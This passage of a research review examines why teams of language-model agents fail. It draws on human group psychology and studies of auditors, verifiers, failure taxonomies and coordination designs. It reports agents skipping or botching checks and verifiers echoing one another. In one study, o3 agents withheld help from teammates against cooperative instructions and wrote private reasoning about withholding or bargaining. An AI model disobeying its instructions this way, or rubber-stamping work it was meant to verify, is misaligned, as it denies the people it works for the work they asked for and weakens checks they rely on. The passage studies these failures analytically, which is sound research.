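For the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, removing the line raised the auditor's accuracy by 41.2 points when the agents were wrong and lowered it by 14.7 points when they were right. These effects cancel out when the agents are wrong about 26 percent of the time, and the threshold for Claude Haiku 4.5 is almost the same. In 60 percent of the GPT-4.1 Mini runs, no agent suspected the right step, and removing the line raised the auditor's overall accuracy from 26.0 to 35.5 percent. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that share was 27 percent, close to the threshold, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

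Stronger auditors had the same weakness. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 8.5 to 39 points from the removal when no agent had suspected the right step. The gain was larger in a second setting, a chain of software vendors, where the removal caused no clear loss when the agents were right.

Arslan also gave the auditor runs without any defect. In the 7,996 runs where no agent had raised an alarm, the auditor never raised one either. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34 percent of the runs with GPT-4.1 Mini and 63 percent of those with Claude Haiku 4.5. Like the echo verdicts in *TeamBench*, the auditor's conclusions depended heavily on what the other agents had already said.

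### Diffusion of responsibility and social loafing

In a 1968 experiment on why people in groups leave a necessary job undone, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in separate rooms discuss college life over an intercom. One supposed student, whose voice was a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else was listening, 85 percent went for help before the recording ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed that four others were listening. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. Each person feels less obliged to act when others could, and may assume that someone already has.

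Social loafing is a reduction in effort. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked people to shout as loudly as they could while blindfolds and headphones kept them from knowing what others were doing. Participants shouted less loudly when they believed others were shouting with them. In later experiments, this effect largely disappeared when people thought someone could measure their individual contribution.

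Diffusion of responsibility could lead a verifier to skip a check because it assumes another agent will do it, while social loafing could lead it to check less carefully. An agent does not get tired or fear embarrassment, so if it behaves like a bystander, its reason may differ from a person's. For instance, training may have taught it to stay within its assigned task.

### Teams that nobody tested as a whole

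*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on agents. It follows up a finding by Shen and colleagues (2026) that teams of agents made less safe choices than a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them. In the other task, they wrote a program to recommend news articles, and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Each task was done either by a single agent or by a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. The table shows how many points higher the single agent's safety score was than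 the team's.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed a harmful result, or tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, the Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than the single agent, although any of the nine agents in a team could have done them. Averaged over the five models, an agent noticed harm in about 27 percent of the team runs on the sepsis task and 7 percent of those on the news task.

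Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of the safety difference these behaviours could account for. On the sepsis task, the single agent scored 24.1 points higher on average. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 3.9 points, so the three behaviours statistically account for 84 percent of the original difference. On the news task they account for 16 percent, which is not significant. These results do not show that missing tests caused the harm, because the researchers only observed which agents tested. A cautious agent might both test more and choose a safer program for other reasons.

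Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. They mean that agents in a team fail to prevent a harm that they would have prevented alone. (Naumov and Tao (2025), whom they cite, use the term for a different situation, in which several agents could each have prevented an outcome, so blame is hard to assign.)

Each of Darley and Latané's students could have gone for help, and nobody had given them a narrower job. But the manager had given each coder one part of the program, so a coder that did not test the whole program may have been following its instructions. This would be the first failure in the refund table, a check that nobody had the job of doing.

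One result counts against this simpler explanation. In some runs, the instructions made every coder responsible for the safety of the whole system. Obedient agents should then have tested the whole system, but this did not reliably close the gap. Making one coder responsible worked better. Diffusion of responsibility would predict this difference. Another possible explanation is that many coders finished their part before there was a complete program to test.

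### Does the presence of others make the difference?

A better test would keep the job the same and change only whether an agent believes others share it. Sidot (2026), in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, found only a small, statistically non-significant difference between verifiers that believed they were alone and those that believed they were part of a chain.

Arslan tested something similar in the supply chain by telling some agents that they were individually responsible for reporting problems and others that they shared this responsibility. The preregistered prediction was that shared responsibility would do more harm as the six steps were split among more companies, but this did not happen with either model.

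An unplanned analysis did find a small effect. Arslan measured how much more often agents raised an alarm in runs with a defect than in runs without one. Individual responsibility increased this difference by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 5.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the effect was clear only with the most emphatic of three wordings, so the model may have been responding to forceful instructions rather than to being alone.

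Agents in teams leave checks undone, but there is little evidence so far that they do so merely because other agents are present. The evidence for social loafing is weaker still, because a verifier that gives an overly optimistic verdict might have been just as careless working alone.

### Why several approvals may count as one

A developer who knows that one verifier misses half of the bad work might add a second and require both to approve. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each approves a bad submission with probability *a*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their verdicts on bad work, then

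P(both approve bad work) = *a*² + *ρa*(1 − *a*)

With the illustrative figures from before, and the same correlation for sound work, two verifiers would give these results:

| Correlation between verdicts | Bad work both approve | Sound work both approve | Share of approved work that is sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 24% | 66% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 73% | 57% |
| 1 (identical) | 49% | 81% | 52% |

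Two independent verifiers let through half as much bad work as one, but they also reject more sound work. If they always reach the same verdict, the second uses more compute without changing the result.

Copies of one model are likely to reach correlated verdicts because they share its blind spots. Using different models reduces this problem, but Arslan warns that models from separate developers can still share biases.

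Verifiers can also depend on the same evidence. Ma and colleagues call this false corroboration, and give the example of procurement, product and finance agents that each write a favourable review from the same dashboard. The approval then records that three departments agree, but if the dashboard is wrong, all three reviews are wrong too. The verifiers in *TeamBench* had a milder form of this problem, because their only test results came from the executor they were judging.

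Even different models can agree because they have all read the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues had three models judge 285 runs and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.74 when they could see the script's verdict and 0.07 when the researchers hid it, so most of the agreement had come from the shared verdict.

Verifiers that disagree can still perform poorly. When the verdict was hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini matched the script in 82 and 83 percent of runs, respectively. So few submissions passed that always answering "fail" would have matched it in 86 percent.

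A check is more independent when its evidence comes from outside the models. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) contrast a model's criticism of its own work with tools whose results do not depend on a model's opinion, such as proof checkers and programs that run a proposed solution. But someone still has to choose the tests, and they can contain the same mistake as the code, as in the bookshop example.

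## Do the concepts predict the failures that have been documented?

A concept predicts failures if it can be used to tell in advance which teams of agents will fail, how they will fail and what change would prevent it. Explaining a failure afterwards by a lack of common ground or of a shared mental model is not a prediction, since an observer can say this about nearly any team that has failed. Transactive memory, for example, does yield predictions. It implies that agents will often send questions about a database to the wrong agent if no agent's context records who has read the manual. It also implies that adding one sentence that names the reader will correct this, and that adding an equally long sentence about something else will not.

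Few experiments on agents have tested the concepts in this way. HiddenBench did, by taking its tasks from research showing that human groups make bad decisions when information is divided among them. Agent teams made bad decisions too. Arslan also tested a preregistered prediction about shared responsibility in a supply chain, and it failed with both models. Most of the other evidence comes from catalogues of failures that researchers compile afterwards. A catalogue can't confirm a prediction, but it can show how many of the failures concern teammates at all.

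### The MAST taxonomy

The best-known catalogue is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read 150 traces, or records of complete runs, from five frameworks for building agent teams, without a list of failures to look for. The researchers turned the experts' notes into 14 failure modes in three groups. Three annotators then labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their final agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88 out of 1.

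OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, covering programming, mathematics and general tasks. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77. These figures show that different readers apply the definitions in much the same way, but they don't show that a label identifies the cause of a failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges may disagree about the detailed cause even when given the same answers and definitions.

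The models are old. More than half of the traces come from GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, and 200 come from CodeLlama, which has only 7 billion parameters. The newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025.

### Which failures concern a teammate

The table gives the frequencies from the latest version of MAST. Cemri and colleagues present them as the prevalence of each mode, but they add up to 100 percent even though a single run can have several labels, so they must be shares of all the labels. The last column is a judgement based on the definitions and is not part of MAST. Other readers might sort some modes differently.

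| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements | 11.8% | None of the three |
| System design | Stepping outside one's role | 1.5% | Who is doing |
| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% | None of the three |
| System design | Losing earlier conversation | 2.8% | None of the three |
| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Unclear |
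| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | None of the three |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking about something unclear | 6.8% | Who knows |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | None of the three |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information | 0.85% | Who knows |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Who knows |
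| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% | None of the three |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% | Unclear |
| Verification | Checking nothing or too little | 8.2% | Who has checked |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% | Who has checked |

About 28 percent of the labels clearly concern who knows, who is doing or who has checked, and most of these concern checking. The share falls to 19 percent if we exclude incorrect checks, on the grounds that a verifier that tests badly may have no false belief about a teammate. It rises to 47 percent if we include the two unclear modes, stopping too early and repeating steps. An agent that stops too early may wrongly think that its teammates have finished, or it may misjudge its own work. An agent that repeats steps may be redoing a teammate's work, but the definition doesn't separate this from an agent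 repeating its own.

Cemri and colleagues attribute the second group to a collapse of "theory of mind", meaning that agents fail to work out what their teammates need to know. But the group's most common mode, acting against one's own reasoning, can also occur in an agent working alone. The three modes that best fit their explanation make up less than 10 percent of all labels.

The rarest mode is the one closest to a hidden profile. In one trace, an agent handling a phone service knew the required username format but did not tell the supervising agent, which did not ask, and the logins kept failing. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which sorts 3,211 failed traces into 26 types, also places poor information sharing among the rarest. These low figures probably reflect the tasks more than the agents. A team that writes a chess program or solves a maths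 problem has few private facts to withhold, and a reader of the trace will notice an omission only by comparing each message with what its sender knew. In CooperBench, where each agent had its own copy of the code, ignoring what a partner had announced accounted for 42 percent of the failures researchers read by hand, compared with 1.9 percent for the most similar mode in MAST.

A common failure mode can also be harmless. *MAST* compared successful and failed runs in two frameworks and concluded that withheld information is probably fatal, because it appeared only in failed runs. Its percentages imply that each framework had only 30 runs, including one failed run with withheld information. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same modes to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones, while repeated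 steps appeared in 71 percent of failed runs and 59 percent of successful ones. Incorrect checking therefore seems to matter more than its share of the labels suggests, and repetition seems to matter less. Part of this difference follows from the definition of incorrect checking, though, since a verifier that approves a wrong final answer has checked incorrectly.

### What newer models do with a directory

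*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) catalogued more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent had private files and could look up the other agents and their advertised abilities in a directory. Some scenarios set the agents against each other, but in the legal and customer service ones they shared a goal.

In the legal scenarios, a lead agent prepared a document with the help of specialists who held some of the files. Leads often contacted nobody, although they had full access to the directory. They wrote to a specialist mainly when the task description named the documents that the specialist held. One lead on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as "not provided" when a teammate it had never contacted had it.

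Transactive memory predicts trouble for a team without a directory, but these teams had one. They failed at an earlier step, because the lead did not consider that a missing document might be in a teammate's files. Similarly, nothing prompted the village leaders in HiddenBench to ask about the dam.

Other failures fit the theory more closely. Some agents asked a teammate about files that were on their own machine. One teammate replied, "I do NOT hold the prime contract", and suggested where to look, but others answered from assumptions without mentioning that they lacked the file. When new specialists joined a team, requests that had gone to the right agent often no longer did, much as human groups struggle after replacing a member. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Their labels come largely from automated analysis,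 and they present the labels as evidence of which failures occur, not how often.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that developers could predict a team's likely MAST failure modes from its configuration alone. In one of its cases, agents that criticised each other's forecasts suppressed a correct minority view, and in another, a pipeline passed on unsupported confidence. But the paper matches these cases to failure modes after the failures had occurred. Even if such predictions succeeded, they would be based on which agents write to each other, without measuring what the agents believe.

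### Five predictions

Research on human teams suggests several predictions about agents, and experiments bear on most of them.

| Prediction | What happened in agent teams | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger teams do worse | Success fell with team size in CooperBench, and discussion helped larger teams less on HiddenBench | Held, but other things changed with size |
| Early explicit plans help | CooperBench pairs with an early plan had fewer merge conflicts, but messages did not raise their success rate | Held for conflicts only |
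| Naming the expert helps | Scores rose on four of five standard tests but hardly changed on the survival tasks | Held in part |
| Shared history helps | None of these experiments compared old teammates with equally practised strangers | Untested |
| Added checkers reduce errors | Some TeamBench teams did better with a verifier and others did worse | Mixed |

The clearest evidence on team size comes from *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of one to five agents worked on the same 20 programming subtasks. Larger teams sent more messages. When the agents chose their own subtasks, adding members did not make teams significantly faster. But when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance and most of them were independent, larger teams generally finished sooner. The prediction should therefore be limited to teams whose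 members depend on each other's work.

The same experiment supports planning early. Teams had a median of 4 failed tests when they started with a fixed division of work, and 19 when they had to agree on one as they went. The researchers supplied the fixed division, so the result shows that a clear division helps but doesn't show that agents can produce one.

Transactive memory correctly predicts that naming the expert will often help. It does not predict that agents will then average the expert's answer with everyone else's, which was the main problem on the survival tasks.

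A record of earlier jobs might teach agents about the task as well as about each other, so a fair test of shared history would give all agents equal practice and keep only some of them with the same partners. Kim and colleagues included a condition in which the roles in TeamBench shared their conversation during a job, but the result was inconclusive, and the condition did not involve past jobs.

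The evidence from TeamBench on whether checkers help is conflicting. Removing the verifier raised the average partial score in the experiment with Gemini-3 Flash. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyses other TeamBench runs, with six models and 28 tasks, and finds that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. Missing sign-offs may explain much of this drop. The default grading requires a sign-off that the verifier normally writes, and single agents often left it out. When failures due only to the sign-off were ignored, the full team's lead over a fully informed single agent fell from 19.5 points to 4.9, which is not statistically significant. Psychology makes no firm prediction about whether a second checker helps. It might catch what the first missed, or, according to diffusion of responsibility, each might leave the job to the other.

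Kim and colleagues add a prediction from the psychologist Ivan Steiner (1972) that a group gains little over a capable individual on tasks where one good solution is enough. Teams scored 15.7 points higher than a single agent on the fifth of TeamBench tasks where the single agent scored lowest, and about 7 to 10 points lower on the three fifths where it scored highest. This fits the prediction, but chance would produce some of the same pattern. A task can be in the lowest fifth because the single agent was unlucky, and a second attempt by anyone would then tend to score higher.

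### The comparison with newly formed teams

TeamBench also directly links one of its results to transactive memory. On average, only 21 percent of the planner's important words reappeared in the executor's work, which Kim and colleagues call consistent with findings on newly formed teams. They cite Wegner's 1987 account of the theory and the 2003 paper that introduced Lewis's questionnaire. Members answer the questionnaire's questions about their team, but it does not measure how many details survive a handoff, so it provides no human figure to compare with the 21 percent.

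Any lossy summary would produce a figure like this, even with no teammate involved. Someone who condenses ten pages of requirements into one page of notes for their own use also loses most of the words.

A simple control would give one agent the full requirements and measure what share of the important words appears in its commands. If that share is also about 21 percent, the measure describes how agents use text and is not evidence about teams. The figure would support transactive memory only if it rose as the same planner and executor worked together, and rose less for agents that had equal practice with changing partners.

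### Limited ability

Agents may fail in teams for the same reasons they fail alone. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures, most of them about agents working alone. When a user's request leaves out a necessary value, lone agents tend to invent one instead of asking. In long conversations, they reread files and repeat commands that have already failed. On web tasks, success rates fell from 40 to 50 percent to below 10 percent when researchers placed the same task inside a longer history. These failures could be mistaken for failures of communication between agents if a description left out that the agent was working alone.

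MAST also supports this explanation. In ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company, CodeLlama agents ignored a teammate's input in 42 of 100 runs. Agents using a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder, did so in 2 of 100, with the same roles and order of conversations. Conversation restarts fell from 50 to 2. The coordination gaps on HiddenBench and in the maze and puzzle experiments are also smaller for stronger models.

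Limited ability at the task can't fully explain these failures, because the same models often succeed alone, as they did on the puzzles in *The Collaboration Tax*. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested teams of 13 models in a survival game. GPT-5.4 earned a high reward for the basic tasks but a much lower one for coordination. Keeping track of a partner may be a separate ability, or it may depend on general skill at using long contexts.

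An experiment could distinguish between these last two explanations. The harness would put the same plan at the same point in each agent's context, as a message from a partner for some agents and as an entry in their own notes for others. If agents overlook the plan equally often in both cases, they have trouble with long contexts. If they follow it when it is in their own notes but overlook it when it comes from a partner, the trouble has to do with teammates.

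### Poor specifications

A developer might reply that the agents simply followed bad instructions. This explanation fits Anthropic's vague research requests, CooperBench's prompt about line numbers, and the lack of any mention in HiddenBench that information was divided.

Cemri and colleagues report that in ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer ended discussions with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements. Clarifying the roles so that only the senior agent could end a discussion raised the success rate with the same model from 25.0 to 34.4 percent, which is three more successes in 32 tasks. But a clear instruction is not always enough. For example, ChatDev wrote a word-guessing game with a fixed list of words even when the user's request ruled one out.

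The explanation from poor specifications overlaps with the one from shared understanding, because people often write vague instructions when they wrongly assume that the reader knows what they know. But if specifications are the problem, an agent with complete instructions for its own part should succeed without knowing anything about its teammates. To test this, researchers could give some agents precise instructions and others vague ones, and tell half of each group what their teammates know and plan. They should also change the job partway through so that the original instructions no longer cover it. If information about teammates helps even the agents with precise instructions, poor specifications cannot be the only cause.

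### Ordinary faults of distributed systems

Networked computers had coordination problems long before language models did. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that agents, like these computers, have only local information, work simultaneously, exchange messages and make errors. Their account meets the standard for a predictive theory because they derived its predictions from established results before testing them on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

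One prediction comes from Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can go when several processors share it. If *p* is the fraction of the work that they can do at the same time and *n* is the number of processors, then

speedup = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*]

Five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90 percent of the work can be done in parallel, 1.7 times if half can, and 1.2 times if 20 percent can. The teams' speedups were in the same order, but on the most parallel jobs they fell significantly short of the limit, mainly because of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

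The other predictions were that agents choosing their own subtasks would interfere with each other more, and that agents with fixed assignments would lose more time waiting for a slow teammate.

| Median result | Work assigned in advance | Agents chose their own work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra delay from the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

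Both predictions held. In the self-organising teams, agents edited the same file simultaneously, overwrote each other's finished work, or started on a function before the code it depended on existed. Shared mental models also predict that a clear division of work will prevent such conflicts, so the failed tests don't support one account over the other. Only the distributed-systems account predicted the drawback of fixed assignments.

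The comparison with computer systems is less useful for predicting failures of meaning. The two Jinja2 agents in CooperBench received every message and worked on separate copies of the code, but they had different ideas of whether an option was on by default. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that agents communicate in ambiguous language, unlike computers with fixed protocols.

A harness could separate the accounts in two steps. It could first rule out the ordinary faults by locking files, guaranteeing message delivery and releasing each subtask only when the work it depends on is complete, so that any remaining failures would need another cause. It could then vary only whether each agent knows how its partner's code will behave. CooperBench comes close to the first step, since software repaired many of the merge conflicts and the best pairs still failed about three quarters of the tasks.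 But a single agent also failed about half of the tasks, so some of the pairs' failures had nothing to do with coordination.

### Withheld help

An agent may know exactly what a teammate needs and still not provide it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with teams of ten copies of one model. There were 100 pieces of information, and each task required four. A public directory always showed correctly who held each piece. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. Agents earned revenue only from their own tasks, but their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue.

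The best strategy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task when it is complete. A program that did this completed an average of 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent as many, and the less capable o3-mini 50 percent. The researchers automated either the requests or the replies to find out why.

| Percentage of the optimum | Agents did everything | Replies automated | Requests automated |
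| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 14.4 | 30.1 |

When replies were automatic, o3 did almost as well as possible, which means it could use the directory, ask the right agents and submit its tasks. When requests were automatic, it still did badly because its agents did not send what others had asked for. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini withhold help, whereas GPT-4.1 mini has trouble with the job itself. In the private reasoning that agents wrote before acting, 39.3 percent of o3's entries contained explicit language about withholding or bargaining, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of a task's value, nearly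 tripled o3's output.

This is good evidence that a correct directory is not enough, but the evidence that agents were unwilling to help is weaker for some models. o3-mini did much worse with automatic requests than without them. In the ordinary condition, the number of pieces it truthfully sent was 95 percent of the number of requests it received, though some of those pieces may not have been requested. Unwillingness alone doesn't explain why help would collapse when software makes the requests. The number of requests may have overwhelmed the agents.

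Even o3 may have misunderstood the rules. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept its own copy of any piece it sent. The bonus may also have worked partly by drawing attention to sending. Listing the three steps of the best strategy, without offering a bonus, raised o3's output by 83 percent.

Before an agent answers a request, researchers could ask a copy of it who needs the piece, whether sending it would raise the system's revenue, and whether the sender would lose anything. If the copy answers correctly and the original still refuses, the agent is withholding help. If the copy gets an answer wrong, the failure is at least partly a failure of understanding. The researchers could also replace the bonus with an equally prominent reminder that sending is free. If the reminder worked as well as the bonus, that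 would suggest o3 had lacked information more than an incentive.

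## Team designs that follow from the concepts, and how they performed

If agents fail because they are wrong about their teammates, a harness might help by giving them a directory of who knows what, a shared record of the work, or evidence for each claim that a job is done. Developers have built all of these but usually combine several in one system, so a better result doesn't show which part helped. Researchers can find out with an ablation, which removes one part and leaves the rest unchanged.

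### A directory built from earlier jobs

A new team has no shared past from which to learn who is good at what. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to supply one with LLMA-Mem, a memory system for teams that do one job after another. After each job, the harness saves an episode, a record of what the agents did, how it turned out and what they learned. Every few jobs, it condenses similar successful episodes into a procedure that agents can reuse.

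The third part, which Wu and colleagues call transactive memory, holds a profile of each agent and a list of the teams that suited each type of task. Each profile records the agent's specialities, its success at different types of task and its past collaborators. The system uses this information to plan jobs and assign roles.

Teams running on each of four models did 100 programming tasks, 100 research tasks and 100 database tasks. Teams with memory had a higher average score than teams without it in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and subject. The mean gain was 1.5 points out of 100, and the largest was 5.9. Planning and communication made up half of each score.

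These results don't show that the directory helped, because Wu and colleagues report no run without it. Their ablations changed only which agents shared a memory and how often the harness wrote new procedures. Their published prompts have places for episodes and procedures but not for the profiles, so the agents may never have seen the profiles while working.

Procedures can also contain knowledge about teammates. One tells agent 1 to write the first version of a program at once, without discussion, and agent 2 to talk to agent 1 before adding to it. Agents that follow this have a shared mental model of the order of work, with or without a directory. (It had been followed by 24 successes and 22 failures, so it was hardly a reliable procedure.)

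A direct test would keep the episodes and procedures but swap the names on the profiles. If the team did equally well with the wrong names, it was not using the directory.

### A library of other agents' work

Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, use the same term for a different design. Their system collects the recorded actions of agents that completed a task and splits them into five-step segments. A working agent can search these segments using its task, its last few steps and its current observation, and it receives a segment from another agent that was in a similar situation.

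This is closer to a library than to a directory. The searching agent can see how another agent solved a similar problem, but it can't find an answer to a question that nobody has written about. It also doesn't learn whom to ask, and the agent that did the work may no longer be running.

The researchers tested 34 models as users of the library. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the success rate rose from 47.1 to 55.1 percent, and to 64.3 percent when a trained program chose the most useful piece. In WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, the rate rose from 18.2 to 20.5 percent, or two more of the 88 tasks.

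The test isolates the library's effect, since the same models did the same tasks without it. It doesn't show that the work had to come from other agents, because an agent's own past successes might have helped as much. The program that chooses the pieces has the closest thing to a directory, because it uses the standard test scores of the agent that produced each piece. It also uses other kinds of information, so how much the scores contributed to the improvement is unknown.

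### A running summary

When agents discuss a problem over several rounds, reading every message fills their contexts, and they may lose track of what the team has agreed. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called CoThinker. It gives each agent a different way of thinking about the problem, and each writes an answer. A model then summarises what the agents agree on, who seems to know what, and which questions remain open. In the next round, each agent reads this summary, its own last answer and the answers of a few teammates, mostly those closest to its own. The harness updates the summary after every round, and at the end, another agent combines the results.

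Shang and colleagues also call their summary a transactive memory system, and unlike Wu and colleagues they ran the team without it.

| Score on maths questions | With the summary | Without the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.2 | 58.4 |

The summary helped one model and hurt or made little difference to the others. Shang and colleagues found that the two OpenAI models often refused to explain their intermediate steps, which left little to summarise. They suggest summarising only final answers. Every agent received the same maths question, so the experiment tested whether a summary helps agents reason, not whether it helps them share facts that only one of them knows.

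### A task list and shared notes

Coding agents are a better test, because each makes changes that the others need to know about. In May 2026, the CooperBench team reran its benchmark with GPT-5.5. In the original study, paired agents could not see each other's code. In one arrangement of the rerun, they worked as peers who shared a repository and could fetch each other's changes. In another, each agent still wrote one feature, but one agent was the lead, who combined the two features and tested the result. This pair also had a task list, a file for shared notes, and a coordination protocol.

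| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two peers with a shared repository | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent, both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member, with the protocol | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead and member, without the protocol | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

These figures don't separate the benefit of shared records from the benefit of having a lead. Nobody had the job of combining the peers' work, and 56 percent of the pairs produced conflicting changes. In those cases the harness tested only the first agent's version, which normally lacked the second feature.

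A smaller experiment kept the lead and removed the other parts one at a time. The full team completed 31 of 50 tasks. Without the task list it completed 20 of 48, and without the shared notes it completed 15 of 46. Both scores would still be lower than the full team's if the remaining runs, which have no result, had all succeeded. A single agent completed 27 of 50, so a lead without shared notes seems to do worse than one agent working alone.

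This is good evidence that shared notes matter, but the difference for the task list is only slightly larger than chance would often produce. It is also unclear what the agents used the notes for. If the member used them to tell the lead where its code was, removing them would have disrupted code delivery as well as the pair's understanding of each other.

Removing the protocol did no harm, and the team finished sooner. Under the protocol, the lead spent turns repeatedly asking the member to mark its tasks as done. A record can therefore be useful even if strict rules for keeping it up to date are not worth the time.

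Sharing everything also caused problems. In 32 percent of the peer pairs, both agents submitted identical code. CooperBench attributes this to agents repeatedly fetching each other's changes until one of the features was lost. Some of these pairs may have succeeded, though, since two agents that have each combined both features will also submit the same code.

### Rules that the harness enforces

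Notes help only if agents act on them, and many agents in the original CooperBench study ignored a plan in their contexts. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents turn what they learn from such failures into rules that software enforces.

In one run, agents repeatedly changed an interface, the part of a program that other code relies on, and broke their teammates' work. At step 12, an agent proposed a rule requiring anyone who changed an interface to compare it with the written specification and provide a current test result before the change could be approved. Every proposal has to name the problem, the evidence for it and the roles responsible. The team adopted the rule at step 21 and amended it twice. From step 26 on, the harness applied the rule to 12 sets of changes, and the team eventually merged 11 of them.

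The main study compared teams of eight agents with and without this way of making rules, across ten software projects and three models. The finished programs fully met 19.8 percent of the requirements when teams used it and 14.1 percent when they didn't. This shows that the process of proposing, adopting and enforcing rules helped as a whole.

Another experiment distinguished the effect of knowing a rule from that of having it enforced. New agents with no memory of earlier work received no rules, a set of rules as text, or the same text with enforcement.

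| What the new agents received | Tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| No rules | 25.4% |
| Rules as text | 34.6% |
| The same rules, enforced by the harness | 41.2% |

The concept of shared mental models predicts the first improvement, because agents that have read the same rules should have more similar expectations. The second doesn't require the agents to believe anything different, because the harness refuses a change that lacks a test whether the agent forgot the rule or never understood it.

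The estimates are imprecise. The benefit of enforcement could be anywhere from 0.7 to 15.6 points, and the ranges for no rules and for rules as text overlap widely. But enforcement also outperformed text by 7.2 points in a second experiment, in which teams developed their own rules.

### What the figure of 79.1 percent compares

Du and colleagues also ran Relic on CooperBench and report that it completed 371 of 469 pairs of features, or 79.1 percent. This figure is not comparable with the 62 percent of the best team in May, because Relic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the May teams ran on GPT-5.5, and because Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 pairs whose tests they judged unfair. One test, for example, required the exact error message "Editing failed", which the task description never mentioned.

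The next table scores every system on the same pairs.

| Pairs completed | 616 pairs, before exclusions | 469 pairs, after exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relic, two peers (Claude Opus 4.6) | 63.0% | 79.1% |
| Lead and member (GPT-5.5) | 63.5% | 74.4% |
| One agent (GPT-5.5) | 56.8% | 66.3% |
| Two peers (GPT-5.5) | 51.5% | 59.1% |

Before the exclusions, Relic was half a point behind the team with a lead. It overtook that team because, as subtracting one column from the other shows, it had completed 17 of the 147 excluded pairs and the team with a lead had completed 42. Excluding unfair tests is reasonable, but here it also removed the pairs on which Relic did worst compared with the others.

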